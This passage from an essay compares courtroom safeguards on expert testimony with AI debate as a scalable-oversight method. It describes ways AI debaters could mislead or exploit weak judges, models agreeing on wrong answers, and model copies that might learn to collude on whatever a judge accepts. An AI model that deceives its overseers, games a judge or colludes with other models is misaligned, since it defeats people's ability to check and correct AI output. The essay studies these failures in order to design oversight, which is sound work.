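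Even a critic trained to help the judge may struggle to learn how. When Kenton and colleagues based a critic's reward on the right answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. Dr Adams would have a similar difficulty, since knowing that a calculation is wrong doesn't tell her how to convince a jury.

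Debate rules with a mathematical guarantee face the same obstacle. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models to play prover–estimator debate, in which one side breaks down a claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing. A stronger model judged the simplest claims, so a weak judge did not cause the failure. Guan and Hou think the problem is more fundamental than model size. But the model they trained had only about a billion parameters and did not always give a valid probability when asked, so a larger one might do better.

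### Questions without an answer key

Mathematics problems suit these experiments because the researchers can check the answers. They also suit the judge, who could solve two thirds of Kenton and colleagues' problems alone and so had something to compare with the critic's claims. Keller's jurors have no such starting point, and neither would a judge deciding whether a research plan was sensible or a summary was fair. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but empty arguments to be harder to recognise on such questions.

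Their experiment may have made the judge's job harder than necessary, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic finds a real mistake in the reasoning, the answer may still be right by luck, so the judge has to work it out independently. On a question about evidence, exposing a flaw might be enough to reject the argument.

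It is just as uncertain whether results with AI judges would hold for people. None of the studies that trained debaters tested them on human judges. Khan and colleagues' human judges read selected arguments, and Wen and colleagues' raters faced a trained model with no opponent. A length limit might restrain a critic when an AI judge favours long answers, but people have other weaknesses, such as the susceptibility to certain styles that Liu and colleagues measured, and a debater with enough practice would probably find them.

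Developers could watch for this by including questions with known answers in every stage of training and tracking how reliably the judge decides them. For questions without definite answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a much stronger model, kept out of training, to estimate how good the results are. But questions with known answers are likely to be easier, so the judge may fail on harder questions first. A trick that works on the small judge may also work on the stronger model. In Arnesen and colleagues' work, the debaters' successful arguments also worked on a new judge.

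## Rules that discipline the contest, in court and in AI debate

Kenton and colleagues' critic overwhelmed its judge until they limited it to 150 words. Courts have many more rules of this kind, because they have never relied only on a fight between the parties to bring out the facts. Most of these rules address a particular way that a contest between experts goes wrong, so AI developers can ask whether each one works and whether they could copy it.

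### Screening experts before the jury hears them

Jurors who can't tell sound toxicology from unsound are less likely to be misled if they never hear the unsound kind. *Daubert* made this screening the job of federal trial judges. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary, the judge considers whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique goes wrong, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. The judge decides only whether Dr Adams's method is good enough for a jury to hear about, not whether she is right about Ruth Keller.

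Federal trial judges became stricter about expert testimony between 1991 and 1998. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compares a survey of judges from 1991, two years before *Daubert*, with one from 1998. Each judge described a recent civil trial with experts. The judges had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25 per cent of the trials in the first survey and 41 per cent in the second. The real increase may be larger, since the surveys left out cases in which the judge excluded every expert.

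Judges usually excluded expert testimony for traditional reasons, such as irrelevance or poor qualifications. Only 18 per cent of the judges who excluded testimony in 1998 cited unreliable methods, and fewer than 2 per cent cited an unknown or excessive error rate. It may be for the best that so few cited error rates, since only 4 per cent of the state judges surveyed in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001) showed a clear understanding of them.

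The figures don't show whether judges excluded the right testimony. In both surveys, the judges' most common complaint was that experts "become advocates for the side that hired them". Bernstein (2007), in *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution*, thinks screening exists to limit the harm from this bias while keeping the benefits of adversarial procedure. He considers screening much better than the permissive rule it replaced, and in *The Unfinished Daubert Revolution* (2009) he credits it with a large fall in dubious science in federal courts. But he argues it has only partly succeeded.

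One reason is that somebody has to object. Bernstein reports that defence lawyers in criminal cases often don't challenge forensic testimony, for lack of time, money or experience. Judges rarely step in themselves. In just 3 per cent of the cases in Krafka and colleagues' 1998 survey, the judge raised a question about admissibility that the parties had not disputed.

Screening also works badly when an expert relies on experience alone. Bernstein borrows the example of an imaginary perfume expert. When a lawyer asks about his data and methods, the expert can only answer that he sniffed the perfume and it was Chanel No. 5. Even if he is sincere, the jury can't know whether other experts would agree, so Bernstein would have several neutral experts sniff the perfume.

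He thinks the test can be too strict in cases like Keller's. It excludes educated guesses about what caused an illness, even when most experts in the field would consider the evidence sufficient. He would admit such guesses, but only from experts who work for neither side.

Rule 702, which contains the screening test, changed again in December 2023. Many courts had been leaving gaps in an expert's data, or mistakes in applying a method, for the jury to weigh. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement, and the expert's opinion must not go further than the method allows. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter of the committee that drafted the change, describes a failed proposal to go further and ban experts from overstating their conclusions, which forensic experts had done in about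 a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and committee members foresaw endless arguments about words like "definitely". The committee also noted that a judge need not make a finding about reliability if nobody objects, so the amended rule still depends on the other side noticing problems.

AI developers could screen debaters by testing them on questions with known answers in the field under debate. A court can't put a toxicologist through ten thousand test cases, but a developer can easily do this with a model. The test would catch a debater who doesn't know the subject, but not one who knows it well and misleads the judge only when that helps it win.

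A draft Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 test to evidence that AI systems produce when no expert presents it. One concern raised in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, is that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. AI debate attempts roughly that, with another AI asking the questions. The committee put off a decision in May 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

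### Relevant evidence that misleads

Under Rule 403, a trial judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion, wasted time or needless repetition substantially outweigh its value as proof. Suppose Keller's lawyers want to show the jury close-up photographs of dying rats. The photographs might make the jurors forget the dose, so the judge could exclude them and let Adams describe the results instead.

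In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed borrowing from these rules for AI debate. Courts have long dealt with high-stakes arguments made to fallible people, and they exclude many things because they think those things mislead people. Developers could train debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees the debate. Verbosity and jargon, which influenced verdicts in Liu and colleagues' experiment, would be natural candidates for exclusion.

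One reader asked why anyone should expect the rules to have evolved towards truth, when they might instead have evolved to suit the legal system. The people who wrote them could also have been wrong about which evidence misleads. O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated purpose, that they admit nearly everything relevant, and that most of the exceptions make sense as corrections for human error. He accepted that a few rules have other purposes, such as protecting conversations between lawyers and their clients.

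This reasonably answers the first point but not the second. Lawmakers have had no record of correct verdicts to learn from, so a mistaken belief about what misleads jurors could have survived for centuries. AI researchers could test whether a type of argument misleads judges by running the same debates with and without it, on questions with known answers. They could then exclude it only if doing so makes verdicts more accurate.

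A mediator also has to judge how much an argument proves before deciding that it misleads more than it helps. If the mediator understands the subject no better than the debate judge does, it may mistake a sound argument for a trick and remove it.

### Making each side show its work

If parties can surprise each other at trial, the opposing expert has no time to find mistakes. Since 1993, a federal rule has generally required each side in a civil case to hand over a written report from every expert it expects to call, giving the expert's opinions, the reasons for them and the information considered. Of those with experience of these reports, 83 per cent of judges and 76 per cent of lawyers told Krafka and colleagues that the reports made the questioning of experts better informed. But of the lawyers who received a report from the other side, 44 per cent said it left out some of the expert's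 opinions and 30 per cent said it did not reveal the basis for the opinions.

The duty applies to experts whom a party expects to call. In the same survey, 32 per cent of lawyers said their client had hired an expert who didn't testify, and more than half of those lawyers had at first thought the expert might testify. There can be innocent reasons for this. But if Keller's lawyers consulted two toxicologists who disappointed them before finding Adams, the jury will probably never find out.

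Developers could go further, because they can keep everything a model writes. Before a debate, they could ask the model the question privately 100 times. If it answers 90 times that the solvent is harmless, the judge could learn this before reading the case for Keller. Those answers wouldn't count as 90 independent opinions, but they would give the judge some idea of how the model answers when it has no side to defend.

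Human experts increasingly have their own AI use to disclose. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the instruction follows a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body.

### Penalties and duties

A witness who knowingly lies under oath commits perjury. Perjury law is a weak deterrent against slanted expert opinions, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the expert didn't believe the opinion. Experts who sincerely lean towards their client are not committing perjury.

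Experts can also be careless. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a man injured in a road accident sued the psychologist who had been his expert. After talking to the other side's expert, she had signed a joint statement that damaged his claim. He said she had been negligent and that he had to settle for much less as a result. The UK Supreme Court ruled five to two that experts are no longer immune from negligence claims by their own clients.

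The majority saw no conflict between a client's right to sue and an expert's duty to the court, because the client hires the expert to carry out that duty. The incentive is lopsided, though. Keller can sue Adams for carelessly conceding too much but has no reason to complain if she carelessly claims too much and Keller wins.

In the laboratory, fines for lying made experts much more truthful, but the experimenters knew every answer. AI developers could add a similar penalty to training if they could check even a small sample of statements. Suppose a false claim raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and auditors catch one false claim in 100. Lying then lowers the debater's expected reward only if the penalty is worth more than five wins (0.05 ÷ 0.01). Developers can set a penalty that large, but auditors must be able to recognise the lie. If they sometimes punish a true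 claim by mistake, debaters will learn to avoid true claims that look false.

In English civil courts, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the person who instructs or pays them, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014). According to the Open University's *The Civil Procedure Rules*, experts must state in their reports that they understand this duty, and they should not act as advocates.

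Such a statement may discourage experts from deliberately slanting their testimony, but it is unlikely to correct a bias they don't know they have. Most of the psychologists in Murrie and colleagues' experiment thought other people were the biased ones. The closest AI equivalent is an instruction to be honest. The evidence there is discouraging, because Kenton and colleagues' critic mostly stopped following its instruction to confirm correct solutions.

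*The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* give English courts a stronger measure. When both sides want expert evidence on an issue, the court may order them to share a *single joint expert*. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35* states a preference for one expert wherever possible. Sharing an expert prevents the parties from shopping for a friendly opinion but, as with court-appointed experts, the expert's work may go unchecked. The parties can still hire advisers to comment on the joint expert's report, if they can afford it.

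Two debaters could likewise agree to ask a third model a narrow question, such as how to convert a rat's dose to a human one. The answer would be of little use if the third model shared their training, so they would need a model with different strengths or a tool such as a calculator.

### Letting the experts question each other

Some courts keep both experts but have them testify together. Peter McClellan, a judge in New South Wales, developed this method, called *concurrent evidence* or "hot-tubbing", in a court that handled land and environmental disputes. *Collaborative Substantiation and Qualification of Expertise in Concurrent Court Testimony* (Fjelstad, 2016) describes the procedure. The experts first meet without lawyers, answer the judge's questions and list where they agree and disagree. At the trial they sit together, and the judge, the lawyers and the other experts can ask them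 questions. Steven Rares, another Australian judge, thinks experts give straighter answers this way because they know a colleague can immediately expose an evasive one.

A 2001 dispute about the borders of the Coonawarra wine region shows the method at its best. One soil scientist, Dr Cass, criticised another's maps and argued that certain terms were unsuitable for describing soils. During the discussion he conceded that he had relied on the same terms to defend a different border. He also admitted, under questions from the other experts that a lawyer might not have known enough to ask, that he had ignored some available data and made errors of scale.

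Fjelstad found no comprehensive study of whether concurrent evidence works. When an Australian tribunal surveyed members who had used it, 95 per cent were satisfied and 73 per cent thought it made the evidence more objective. In England, the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation Since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) also drew on participants' opinions. According to the law firm Stewarts, it concluded that the method improves the evidence, sharpens the focus and saves court time. Stewarts adds that lawyers had shown little interest in using it, and the Law Gazette reports that it doesn't necessarily reduce costs. These findings are evidence that judges like the procedure, but nobody has tested whether it helps them reach the right decision more often, and an expert may concede a point because the other expert is more forceful.

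*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, tries something similar with AI models, and does have an answer key. Two strong models answer a difficult multiple-choice question separately. The researchers kept 620 cases in which one model was right and the other wrong. The models then proceed as follows:

1. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the particular premise or step that they disagree about.
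2. Each reconsiders its answer in light of the crux, then keeps it or adopts the other's.
3. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
4. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

| Correct answers | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
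| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, with no exchange | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The reported average gain over debate is 12.9 percentage points, most of it from the second pair of models. Debate was also a low baseline here, since a judge who tossed a coin between the two models' answers would have been right half the time. Always believing the better model would have beaten both methods.

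The judge also did very little. The models reached agreement in about 98 per cent of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. That judge's final answers were right only about 63 per cent of the time, so the models must have agreed on a wrong answer in about 35 per cent of cases. The paper calls this an "agreement trap". With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution.

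This method therefore places trust in the models instead of the judge. The researchers did not train the models, and they assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly. If training rewarded agreement, two copies of a model could learn to agree on whatever the judge would accept, which is why Irving and colleagues chose not to reward both debaters together. Court experts who give evidence together in a "hot tub" still have opposing lawyers present, which gives some protection against the experts agreeing because it suits them.

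### Who would notice a breach?

Some rules are easy to enforce. Software can count words. For others, the enforcer needs much of the knowledge that the judge lacks.

| Safeguard | What someone has to notice | Can they do it without knowing the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Word limits and verified quotations | A statement that is too long, or a changed quotation | Yes |
| Disclosure | A missing report, or a study that the report omits | A missing report, yes; a missing study, often not |
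| Screening | A method that can't support the conclusion | Only when the fault is crude |
| Exclusion under Rule 403 | Evidence that misleads more than it proves | Seldom, apart from repetition and obvious appeals to emotion |
| Penalties for lying | A false statement, and usually that the speaker knew it was false | No, unless a document contradicts it |
| Duty to the court | An opinion that leans towards the client | No |
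| Concurrent evidence | An evasive or mistaken answer | The other expert can notice it, but the judge must then decide whom to believe |

Courts mostly rely on the opponent to object when an expert breaks a rule. This helps because a judge can usually check whether a report leaves out the largest study more easily than whether a solvent damages kidneys. But an objection that a method is unreliable can start another battle of experts before the same judge. The rule also has no effect if the opponent never objects, as with many of the defence lawyers Bernstein describes.

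AI developers have more power than a court on questions with known answers, because they can detect and penalise every falsehood. On questions that nobody can check, they can fully enforce only the formal rules, and a debater can follow all of those rules while exploiting the judge's mistakes.

### A jury of debate judges

Debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, therefore proposes *debate by jury*, in which several people judge the same debate. He calls this a partial remedy because it works only if the jurors' mistakes are fairly independent.

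Suppose nine jurors vote, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, whatever the others think. The chance that at least five are right is the sum of

C(9, *k*) × 0.6*ᵏ* × 0.4⁹⁻*ᵏ*

for *k* from 5 to 9, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from nine. It comes to 73 per cent. With 99 jurors it would be about 98 per cent.

Now suppose the false side uses jargon that impresses all the jurors and lowers each one's chance of being right to 40 per cent. A jury of nine, deciding by majority, is then right only 27 per cent of the time, and a jury of 99 about 2 per cent, so enlarging the jury makes the shared mistake more likely to prevail.

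Juries are also less useful if their members tend to be wrong about the same questions, even when most members are usually right. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for how much the share of mistaken votes varies by chance:

(1/*K*) × *ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *K* is the number of judges, *ε* is how often each one errs, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Dividing *K* by the part in square brackets gives the number of independent judges that would vary as much. If *ρ* is 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. The study's best jury of three models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the best single model, at 89.55 per cent, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

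People probably differ from each other more than these models do, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that majority votes of three readers improved on individual judgments. Training might undo part of this advantage. Exploiting one juror's quirk gains a debater only one vote, so a debater trained against juries has more reason to look for weaknesses that most people share. Developers would need to choose jurors who are misled by different things, and keep checking that this remains true.

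### Mistakes in unknown places

A debate could also allow for human errors without anyone having to find them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people answer at most a small share *ε* of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share *ε* of all questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds no matter which answers, up to that share, are wrong.

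For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and *ε* is 1 per cent, so Bob can replace 100 answers. If Keller's case rests on how people read one biopsy, Bob can replace that answer and she loses, even if the biopsy proves her case. If it rests on 500 studies and people think 400 of them support her, he can only reduce that number to 300, and she still has a majority. Like prover–estimator debate, the method favours conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

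Bob can't write out his choices for every possible question. Irving suggests freezing a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy, at each question, whether to replace the answer. The copy returns to the same state after each question, so it can't adjust its choices to the course of the argument. Developers would test it on a sample of ordinary questions to check that it stays within the allowance. But the copy would have to plan for a lot in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

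He also points out that it matters which questions the allowance applies to. People may be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer nearly every debate to those questions. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised two further problems in reply. Developers can't measure *ε* on questions whose answers nobody knows. And if only a tiny fraction of all answers bear on a question, Bob may be able to replace all of those, so that Alice can't win even when she is right. Irving answered the first problem. Where more time and expertise give better answers, developers could use those answers to estimate how often people are wrong. Otherwise they could raise the allowance until debate stops producing useful work and then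 lower it slightly, which he admitted "isn't amazing". This method would set the allowance by how much usefulness developers are willing to lose, so people might still be wrong more often than it allows for.
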